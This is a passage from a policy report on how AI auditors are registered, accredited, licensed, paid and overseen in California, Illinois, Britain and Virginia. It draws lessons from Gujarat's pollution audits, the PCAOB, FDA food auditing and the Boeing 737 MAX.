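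NTIA sensibly recommended that, where a field lacks settled standards, auditors should "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation", in a passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. AB 1405 also allows for missing standards by requiring recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois has no such qualification, so a developer unhappy with a finding could argue that no accepted standard supports it.

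An Illinois auditor can reduce that risk by separating its formal opinion from its expert judgment. The formal opinion can cover whether the developer did what the Act and its own framework required, using established methods of gathering evidence. If the auditor also thinks the safety tests were too easy, it can say so as expert judgment and explain its reasoning.

Auditors learn which methods work partly by trying them, so delaying audits until every standard is ready would also delay the standards. But if audits start now, the first firms' methods may become "generally accepted" only because there were no alternatives. The Illinois report must describe its methodology, so rival auditors and researchers can object before that happens, unless the developer redacts the description.

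## Registration, accreditation, certification and licensing of auditors

Customers who can't judge an audit report themselves can check whether anyone has vetted the auditor. California will have a public register of auditors, British organisations are developing a professional qualification, and Virginia may require auditors to get official permission to work. These schemes check very different things, and most of the demanding ones do not exist yet.

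| Form of recognition | What somebody checks | Who checks | What a customer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (California, by January 2029) | Nothing that the law specifies; the auditor supplies details about itself | A state agency keeps the list | The auditor has identified itself and described its methods |
| Designation (California, criteria due by January 2028) | Expertise, methods and independence | The same agency | Officials thought the organisation could assess AI risks |
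| Accreditation | Whether a certification body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body | The body can do one defined kind of audit properly |
| Certification of people (Britain, planned) | An individual's skills | Undecided | The person had those skills when assessed |
| Licensing (Virginia, under study) | Undecided | A new or existing state agency | Depends on the test, but nobody may lawfully work without passing it |

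### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without an entry in the state's AI Auditor Registry, according to the text reproduced by CalMatters. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 would have imposed this requirement two years earlier, but only for audits that a state statute required an independent third party to conduct. The signed version covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, including one the company orders voluntarily.

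A firm that checks whether Anthropic followed its published safety framework, which another California law requires the company to follow, will therefore need to register. A team that only tests whether Claude can write exploits probably won't, because it isn't assessing the company's controls. Some of the best-known evaluators may never appear on the list, and their absence won't indicate how good they are.

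To register, an auditor gives the Government Operations Agency its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure, which is the most useful item because it has to name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. If a firm advertised that its tests catch 95% of jailbreaks, a customer could look up where the figure came from, unless the firm had redacted the explanation as a trade secret. Auditors must update this information within 90 days of a material change.

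The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the entry. The law does not require it to test applicants or verify their answers first. AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it expressly provides for an investigation only after a complaint. Registration also binds the auditor to the law's conduct rules. One of these would bar the hypothetical start-up founders, who left a developer eight months ago, from auditing the systems they had been responsible for there.

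The annual fee may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The amount is still undecided and will depend heavily on how many auditors sign up. If the register cost $600,000 a year to run, 600 auditors could cover this by paying $1,000 each, but 60 would have to pay $10,000 each. Either fee would be negligible for a large accounting firm but might be significant for a two-person consultancy.

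Anyone, including an auditor's own employees, can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps each report until ten years after the auditor leaves the register and can pass it to other state agencies for enforcement. The law does not require the agency to publish these reports, and unless it chooses to, customers cannot tell from the register whether an auditor has been reported.

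A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but AB 1405 sets no penalty for a firm that sells audits without registering. The Attorney General might be able to sue such a firm under California's general law against unfair business practices, but an explicit fine would be a clearer deterrent.

California bars unregistered auditors, but registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, as a licence based on a test would. It helps the state trace auditors who do bad work. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported the bills, overstates what the state checks when it describes California as creating a "state licensing process".

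Licensed accountants are a partial exception. They have passed exams, and if the agency finds that one has broken AB 1405, California's accountancy board must investigate. A customer can infer that they have professional training and answer to a regulator with its own powers, but that training was in accounting, so the customer still has to ask who on the team understands AI.

### What SB 813 adds

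On the same day, Newsom signed a second bill covering auditors' expertise, which registration does not check. The final text, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). These are auditors that the agency has recognised as having demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so.

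An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, with documents that let the agency verify them. When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider whether an organisation has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. After its first year, an IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

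The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write a standard around its own product, but does less to prevent a standard that all of them would find easy to meet. The agency must consult auditors, academics and consumer groups "as appropriate", but the law doesn't guarantee them membership in the groups. The legislature will receive a report on the groups' findings.

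A mid-2026 version of the bill would have created a stronger body, a state commission to publish standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set of standards would have covered compliance with California law, and a more advanced set would have covered systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The signed law has no commission. Instead, the agency writes criteria for choosing auditors and, with the working groups' help, identifies audit standards, most of which other organisations will presumably have written.

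The bill also came to offer developers less legal protection for having an assessment done. In early 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over injury or damage could have used the certificate as a defence to liability. An amendment reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the law as signed, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was sensible because developers have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier when a certificate can defeat a lawsuit, and California had no agreed standards for detecting one.

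The drawback is that developers have less reason to hire an IVO. The law does not require anyone to engage one to build or deploy AI in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary. Demand will have to come from customers, insurers, or other laws that require an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects some of those laws to follow. She told CIO Dive that California had taken "the first step in what will ultimately be a more complex ecosystem".

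The first mandatory audits of frontier developers in Illinois can begin on 1 January 2028. California's criteria are due the same day, and California's law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. A developer choosing an auditor for Illinois in late 2027 may therefore have no official list to consult.

### How accreditation works

California's agency will judge auditors directly. In many other industries, a national accreditation body judges the auditors and usually does not assess the companies they audit. In Britain, for example, a factory that wants a certificate for its quality controls hires a certification body, and the national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that certification body.

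Assessors from the accreditation body read the certifier's procedures, examine its files, interview its staff and watch some of its auditors at work on a real client. They look for competence, consistency and impartiality, for example whether the people who sell certificates can influence the people who decide on them. They return at intervals to check that the certifier has maintained its standards. Accreditation applies only to a defined scope, so a body accredited to certify food safety systems has not shown that it can certify anything related to AI.

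The main international standard for this in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews with which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. A certifier seeking accreditation in this field must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. UKAS has been developing its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers on that basis.

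ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, notably on what the certifier's auditors must know. It is meant to keep auditors who lack this knowledge from working alone. An experienced auditor of factory controls, for example, might approve a company's procedure for testing models without noticing that the tests could not detect the risk they were meant to measure.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company has an orderly way of making decisions about risk, so even a properly issued certificate provides little information about a particular model. Suppose a developer has a written policy on biological risks, a manager responsible for it, a record of tests on each new model, and a quarterly meeting to review the results. An auditor could properly certify this management system. The developer's latest model might still give a novice usable instructions for making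 a pathogen, because the tests were too easy or because managers reviewed a bad result and accepted the risk.

The customer also has only the company's word about the model itself, because the accreditation body vouches for the certifier and the certifier vouches for the management system. The certificate has some value, since a company with no records of its tests is hard to audit. But a buyer who wants to know what a model will do needs test results for that model.

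### Why Britain chose to start with people

To raise the quality of AI assurance, the British government chose to start with professional certification or registration for individuals. AI assurance is a broad term for evaluating AI systems and reporting on how far people can trust them. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compared this option with certifying the processes that auditors use and accrediting whole firms.

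Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular method, such as a bias audit. DSIT thought this could make different firms' work more consistent and easier to sell abroad. However, auditors often combine several methods to suit a client, and best practice is still changing. A certificate could keep a method in use after people had found a better one, and it might give the false impression that experts agreed. DSIT also worried about the cost, citing a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the expense.

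DSIT thought accreditation was promising but premature. AI assurance firms' services vary so much that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and few standards exist to support narrower requirements. DSIT thought the most feasible step was for assurance firms to have their own management systems certified. Like a developer's certificate, this would only show that a firm handles its work in an orderly way. It wouldn't show that the firm's testers are competent.

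The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit argued in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that the bar for accreditation should be high enough to ensure quality but not so high that it shuts out new firms, which may bring better techniques. Shutting them out is a danger in AI, where a five-person start-up may know more about testing agents than an accredited firm with 5,000 staff.

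Certifying individuals avoids some of these problems. Specialists keep their qualifications when they change employers, so a new firm can show its competence by hiring qualified people. Individual certification would also help with a weakness in the Illinois Act, which lets a firm rely on specialists it once employed and send other people to do the audit. Illinois requires the report to name the team, and if there were a professional register, readers could look up each name.

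A certificate for individuals has to cover an unusual mix of skills. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied AI auditors for the roadmap and found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who make technical assessments need deeper knowledge of how complex systems work. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and the sector in which a system operates. Assurance firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. Because governance and technical audits require different skills, customers would learn too little about an auditor from one general exam and more from separate qualifications.

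The word "registration" could mislead anyone comparing the two countries. In the roadmap, professional registration means that an authority has assessed a person's skills and experience against professional standards, as with British dentists. In California, an AI auditor registers by filling in a form. If Britain goes ahead, auditors in the two places could use the same title after very different checks.

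DSIT also considered it premature to regulate the profession immediately, and instead proposed a consortium to do the preparatory work. In June 2026 ministers announced one led by BCS, the British professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the first year's tasks, which include a skills framework, guidance on the information auditors need from companies, and a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a register to show who follows it. The members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that set out its views on the profession in *Going pro* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

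A register tied to a code of ethics could appear before any test of skill. Its members would have promised to behave well, which has some value if they can be expelled for breaking that promise, but customers might mistake the listing for evidence of expertise. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, names AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification because it is the most mature part of the market.

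### Has the new British government kept the plan?

The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has since left office. In July 2026 its successor announced that it would break up the department responsible and move its functions to other departments, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). A plan that depends on several bodies cooperating for years can easily lapse when its department is broken up.

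So far the work has continued. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, kept the AI brief. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) reported that in September the National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement, part of the roadmap's £11 million innovation fund, asked for evidence on which testing problems it should tackle first. At the end of November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", though Buckley works for techUK, which is helping to deliver it.

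The new government's announcements have had a different emphasis. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, Narayan (2026) promised stronger cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also stressed that the state needs its own experts to test advanced AI. These plans are compatible with a profession of private auditors, but they suggest that ministers have more urgent concerns.

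The government has kept the preparatory work, but the certification scheme it is meant to lead to is still only a possibility. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a meeting in September, said that the sector still had no agreed framework of competencies and no professional body to uphold standards. A British customer choosing an auditor today has little more official help than before the roadmap.

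*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests a quicker route for the most sensitive work. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and government buyers could choose from the resulting list. Firms would have a reason to apply because certification would lead to public contracts, which California's voluntary scheme can't guarantee. The institute would need a wider remit, though, and it can spare only a limited number of technical staff from testing models.

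### A tiered programme for frontier auditors

Most of the British plan concerns AI in general, including recruitment software and hospital systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes a scheme designed for the few developers at the frontier. It would introduce tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialist subjects, and require accreditation for audits at AAL-2, the second of its four assurance levels, and above.

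Tiers would address the worry about shutting out new firms. An auditor could begin with limited work through an API, build a record, and apply for a higher tier once it could protect more sensitive material. Endorsements would show which subjects a firm is qualified to audit. A firm might qualify to audit a company's cybersecurity tests but need a partner for biology. A customer who read "accredited for AAL-2, cybersecurity" would learn how deep an audit the firm could carry out and on what subject.

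Accreditors normally judge applicants by watching them work, but the top two assurance levels are still a matter for research and pilots. Until someone has carried out audits at those levels, an accreditor would have none to observe. It could sensibly open accreditation at the lower levels first and grant provisional status for pilots at the top two. Accreditation also needs an authority that developers, governments and customers all accept, and none exists for frontier AI.

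### Licensing, from Malta to Virginia

Licensing goes further because it removes unapproved auditors from the market. A Virginia law enacted in 2026, HB 797, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an existing or new state agency could license independent verification organisations, and to recommend legislation. According to the Transparency Coalition, a bill could come before legislators early in 2027.

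The commission will have to decide what a licensed auditor must know. The Transparency Coalition describes the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the only generally recognised one, but this overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and it mainly advises organisations that build or use AI. A state could ask applicants to show they understand it, but that would be a weak test of whether they could find a model's hidden capabilities or notice that a developer's evaluation was too easy.

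Malta offers an earlier example of state approval. Under laws passed in 2018, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority approved "systems auditors" to examine blockchain platforms and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) against its requirements. The authority then decided whether to certify the technology. It extended the scheme to AI under the country's 2019 AI strategy. Auditors had to satisfy the authority of their competence before it approved them, so Maltese approval was better evidence of competence than a Californian registration number will be.

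Certification was voluntary, so the auditors had work under the scheme only if developers wanted a certificate. The authority later opened a "sandbox" where young companies could work towards its requirements in stages, perhaps because many could not manage a full audit. Demand would be similarly uncertain in Virginia if the state licensed auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. A firm would pay for an exam and an application in the hope that customers or a later law would make the licence worth having.

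A licence can show that auditors know how to audit, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had licensed accountants, but it approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition cites the case to show that a bad audit can destroy an auditor.

The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, took a milder approach. It proposed that NIST write voluntary specifications for internal and outside assurance of AI, and that an advisory committee recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that provide it. Auditors would not have needed permission to work. A federal scheme would spare them from qualifying separately in California, Illinois and Virginia. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent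 technical assessments, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction. Until Congress passes a federal scheme, a firm that works nationally has to follow each state's rules.

### Whether to wait for standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 because, like the Business Software Alliance, it thought the field lacked proper standards. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025) summarises a July 2025 hearing at which the Chamber's Laura Bennett called the bill premature and warned that a registry without standards would "breed distrust". Customers might treat registered firms as vetted, hire a bad one, and then stop trusting any of them.

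The signed law partly addresses this concern. The state's website must carry a prominent notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement, and auditors must disclose which standards they use. But every advertisement for a covered audit must clearly show the auditor's registration number, and the law doesn't require the notice to appear beside it. A customer who sees "California Registered AI Auditor No. 47" in a brochure may never visit the website. The Chamber's fear is reasonable on this point, and the agency could reduce the risk by using its regulatory power to require the notice in advertisements too.

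SB 813 addresses another part of this by starting the search for standards a year before the register opens. The state could still have many registered auditors by 2029 and very little agreement on what a good audit looks like.

A more scientific reason for caution is the AI Security Institute's early view that its tests could not certify a system as safe. The institute was talking about AI systems, and a person can be a competent auditor without being able to promise that a model is safe. But if experts don't know which tests reliably reveal a dangerous capability, an examiner can't easily grade an auditor on choosing the right ones.

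The objection is much weaker for checks on company records, which existing attestation standards cover. A scheme could recognise auditors for this work first and add an endorsement for testing dangerous capabilities as the methods improve. It would have to label the difference clearly, or the public would take a firm's recognition for checking records as evidence that it could assess bioweapons risks.

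Waiting also has a drawback, because companies already sell AI assurance. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024, though independent auditors made up a relatively small part of it. Private certificates in AI assurance also exist, but DSIT found it hard to judge their quality, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In the United States, the companies that signed the White House accord have to choose their auditors with hardly any official guidance.

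When customers can't tell good auditors from bad, the bad ones have an advantage on price. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million and a superficial one $300,000, and both end in a signed report. A developer that mainly wants something to show its customers will buy the cheaper one. The careful firm has to lower its standards or find other work, and over time fewer careful firms will be left to help write auditing standards.

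California's register won't solve that problem, because both firms can join it. But it creates a public record of who sells audits and what they say about their methods, which journalists, rivals and regulators can check. That seems worth having even before standards exist, as long as nobody mistakes being listed for a mark of quality.

Accreditors can also test auditors without experts having to agree on how to do an audit. Laboratory accreditors often send the same sample to several laboratories and compare their answers with a known result. An accreditor could do the same with AI auditors by giving each applicant a model with a hidden fault and a set of company records in which one safety review took place too late. Applicants could use any method they liked, and the accreditor would publish what each one found. A good score would show only that a firm can find the kinds of fault somebody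 thought to plant, but the results would give a buyer choosing between two registered auditors much more information than a 500-word description.

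## Who appoints, pays, inspects and disciplines auditors

An auditor who could find every fault planted in an accreditation test may still have a reason not to report a real one, because the company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The company keeps this control even when fees that depend on the result are banned.

Companies in most other industries also choose and pay their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes across American regulation and found this arrangement in all six that rely on private third-party auditors, including those for organic food, children's products and company accounts. There is good evidence that it affects audit results. Vehicle owners tend not to return to emissions testing stations that fail their cars, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that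 monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an AI auditor has found a serious problem at a developer. Its next contract there would last five years and bring in $1 million in profit. The auditor has a 90% chance of winning that contract if it hides the problem and a 40% chance if it reports it. Reporting the problem therefore lowers the auditor's expected profit from $900,000 to $400,000.

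Suppose an auditor would gain $500,000 by hiding a problem. Exposure would cost the auditor $4 million in fines and lost clients, but only 5% of false reports ever come to light. The expected penalty is 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, so the auditor would expect to come out $300,000 ahead by hiding the problem. Reporting it would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were higher than one in eight.

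An inspector could achieve that by repeating a fifth of all audits and recognising 80% of the false reports among them, which would give each false report a 16% chance of exposure. Alternatively, an outside body could assign auditors their work, so that no report affected an auditor's future income.

| Arrangement | Profit lost by reporting the problem | Expected penalty for hiding it | What pays better |
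|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, 5% chance of exposure | $500,000 | $200,000 | Hiding it |
| Company chooses, 16% chance of exposure | $500,000 | $640,000 | Reporting it |
| Outside body assigns, 5% chance of exposure | $0 | $200,000 | Reporting it |

The figures are invented, and many auditors would report the problem whatever the consequences for them. But the size of the penalty matters a great deal. Fines alone may be too small, and losing the right to audit is a much stronger threat. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall* counts 33 cases in 2025 in which the US accounting oversight board punished people or firms over the performance of an audit, with penalties totalling $17.6 million, or about $530,000 a case. Many of those punished were probably much smaller than a firm that could audit OpenAI, but a fine of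 that size would barely outweigh the $500,000 in the example even if exposure were certain.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to change these incentives. It reports a two-year randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

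In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300. On average they paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

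The sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed scheme and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per plant.
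- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also made repeat checks at a sample of plants in the old scheme and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

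The reform made such false readings about 80% less likely. This was not simply because better auditors joined the reform, since audit firms that worked under both schemes at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed one. Some false reporting continued under the reform, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

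Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed scheme. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. Moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it exceeded ten times the limit.

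The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because measuring properly cost about $520 more per plant than faking the measurements, and the average payment rose by only about $420. Accuracy bonuses seem to have helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when they began, though that comparison was not randomised. The reform also did nothing about plants that skipped the audit, and around 30% filed no report under either scheme.

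The researchers roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. One obvious weakness is that auditors and the people checking them could eventually learn to collude, and two years may be too short for this to show.

### What carries over to AI

The financial incentive is much the same in AI, and so is the value of an auditor whose next job does not depend on pleasing the client. Gujarat already had certified auditors and rotation before the reform, which suggests that it is unwise to rely on those measures alone.

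Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI because two honest teams may get different results from the same model, whereas two teams that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings. If one team finds that 2% of 1,000 harmful requests get past a model's safeguards and the other finds 3%, chance could easily explain the gap. If the second team finds 30%, the first may have been lazy or dishonest, the second may have thought of a better jailbreak, or the developer may have changed the model between tests.

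An inspector can avoid some of these problems by checking the parts of an audit that should come out the same twice. It can compare the dates in a report with the server logs, or rerun saved tests on a stored copy of the same model version. These checks would catch invented results but not a test that was too easy. Paying AI auditors a bonus for matching a second team's findings would also be risky, because both teams could earn it by running the same standard tests and never looking for anything new.

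Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Frontier AI has far fewer, and some of them have worked for the developers they would audit, so a random draw might have only two or three eligible firms to choose from. Auditors may also need months to understand a frontier developer, which is longer than pollution auditors need to understand a plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's affairs, which would suit audits of frontier developers.

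Finally, an honest report changes little unless somebody acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity, but the fines in the Illinois Act would be too small to matter much to the largest AI companies.

### The accounting board after Enron

In the United States, listed companies still pay their own auditors, but a public body now inspects the auditors' work. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, and many people think its fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards and inspects their work. It can punish violations by fining auditors, barring individuals or revoking a firm's registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission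 (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

A levy funds the board that inspects auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* puts the levy for 2026 at $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and look for cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Such a deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors open to these inspections did better work than auditors, mostly foreign, whom the board could not inspect. Another study found that inspections drove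 weaker firms out of the market.

Inspectors can become too close to the firms they inspect. Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, joined KPMG and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. Staff at any AI inspection body will face the same temptation, because the firms they inspect will want to hire them.

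Recent inspection results are mixed. Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) reports that inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and found deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% a year earlier. The rate fell from 20% to 8% at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), but rose slightly to 26% among foreign firms in the big global networks. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) put the failure rate for audits of brokers at 66%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes worsening results worldwide since 2022.

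CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient, though it acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The article puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improved inspection results at 1 in 14,000. That is strong evidence that something changed, but the change could be in the firms' work or the board's standards. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board removed any findings.

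Enforcement has also varied with the board's leadership. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* describes findings and sanctions falling under one chair and rising under the next, Erica Williams. Cornerstone Research calculates that the board finalised over 98% of its 2025 penalties for auditing failures before Williams left.

The PCAOB is still active. In November 2026 it moved to strip 97 audit firms of their registration. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes this as the largest mass revocation in the board's history. The board has also created five units within its enforcement division, including one called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). A firm considering a false report has to guess how strict the board will be several years from now, and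 the last few years make that hard to predict.

### Food inspectors and Boeing's engineers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can punish bad auditors more directly. Raji and colleagues explain that, under its programme for accredited food-safety auditors, the FDA can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if food from a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness, or if the auditor refuses to hand over its records.

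The sanction for an outbreak gives auditors a reason to worry about what happens after they leave, and the FDA can impose it without proving dishonesty. But it comes after people have fallen ill, and it could punish a careful auditor for contamination nobody could have foreseen. Before striking off an auditor, an AI regulator that copied this sanction would need to investigate what the auditor could have known.

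The programme is also voluntary and covers only foreign suppliers, while many American farms and factories use private auditors outside it. In 2011 a private auditor rated Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, "superior" with a score of 96%. Within weeks, listeria from its melons had started an outbreak that killed 33 people. The programme was not yet running, and it would not have covered a domestic grower anyway.

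The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates checks to the company being checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let authorised Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A fault in one sensor could make the aircraft's new flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly, and the software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software, and reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work.

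Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government. AI regulators will be tempted to delegate for the same reason. If they accept a developer's test results, they need enough expertise to recognise which results to question, and the developer's staff need a way to contact the regulator without going through a manager.

### Company-chosen auditors under the Digital Services Act

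The EU's Digital Services Act is a more recent test of letting companies choose their own auditors. Platforms must publish each annual audit report and say how they will act on its recommendations or why they will not.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The site had again refused to check the age of all its visitors, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

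An auditor can criticise a paying client and still do the next year's audit. This counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument, although the two may have had a contract for several years. The lack of age checks was also unusually hard to hide, because anyone could visit the site and see it. An auditor who found an embarrassing test result in OpenAI's private files would face a harder choice. A few frank reports also cannot show how often auditors leave something out. Finding that out in Gujarat took repeat checks, which the Digital Services Act does not require.

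The bad rating did not change Pornhub's policy either. The European Commission can fine a platform, but the auditor can only report.

Auditors also have to judge for themselves which risks matter, rather than accept the company's choice. Scott and Jahangir note that X is under investigation over sexual images made by its chatbot Grok, yet its risk assessment discussed fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere. An auditor who checked only the risks that X emphasised could write an accurate report that misses the main problem. OpenAI's first audit of ChatGPT will involve the same kind of judgment.

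### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues proposed an AI audit oversight board in 2022, drawing on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest body. It would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also decide whether companies must change auditors regularly and whether auditors may sell them other services. To make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, Raji and colleagues favoured having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

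They also suggested that the board might vet outsiders and that approved auditors could then get "mediated access", which means using a system without possessing it. Their example was a US government test of facial recognition, in which companies supply their models through a purpose-built interface that lets the government test them while protecting the technology. This works well for measuring error rates but would not give an auditor internal emails or staff interviews.

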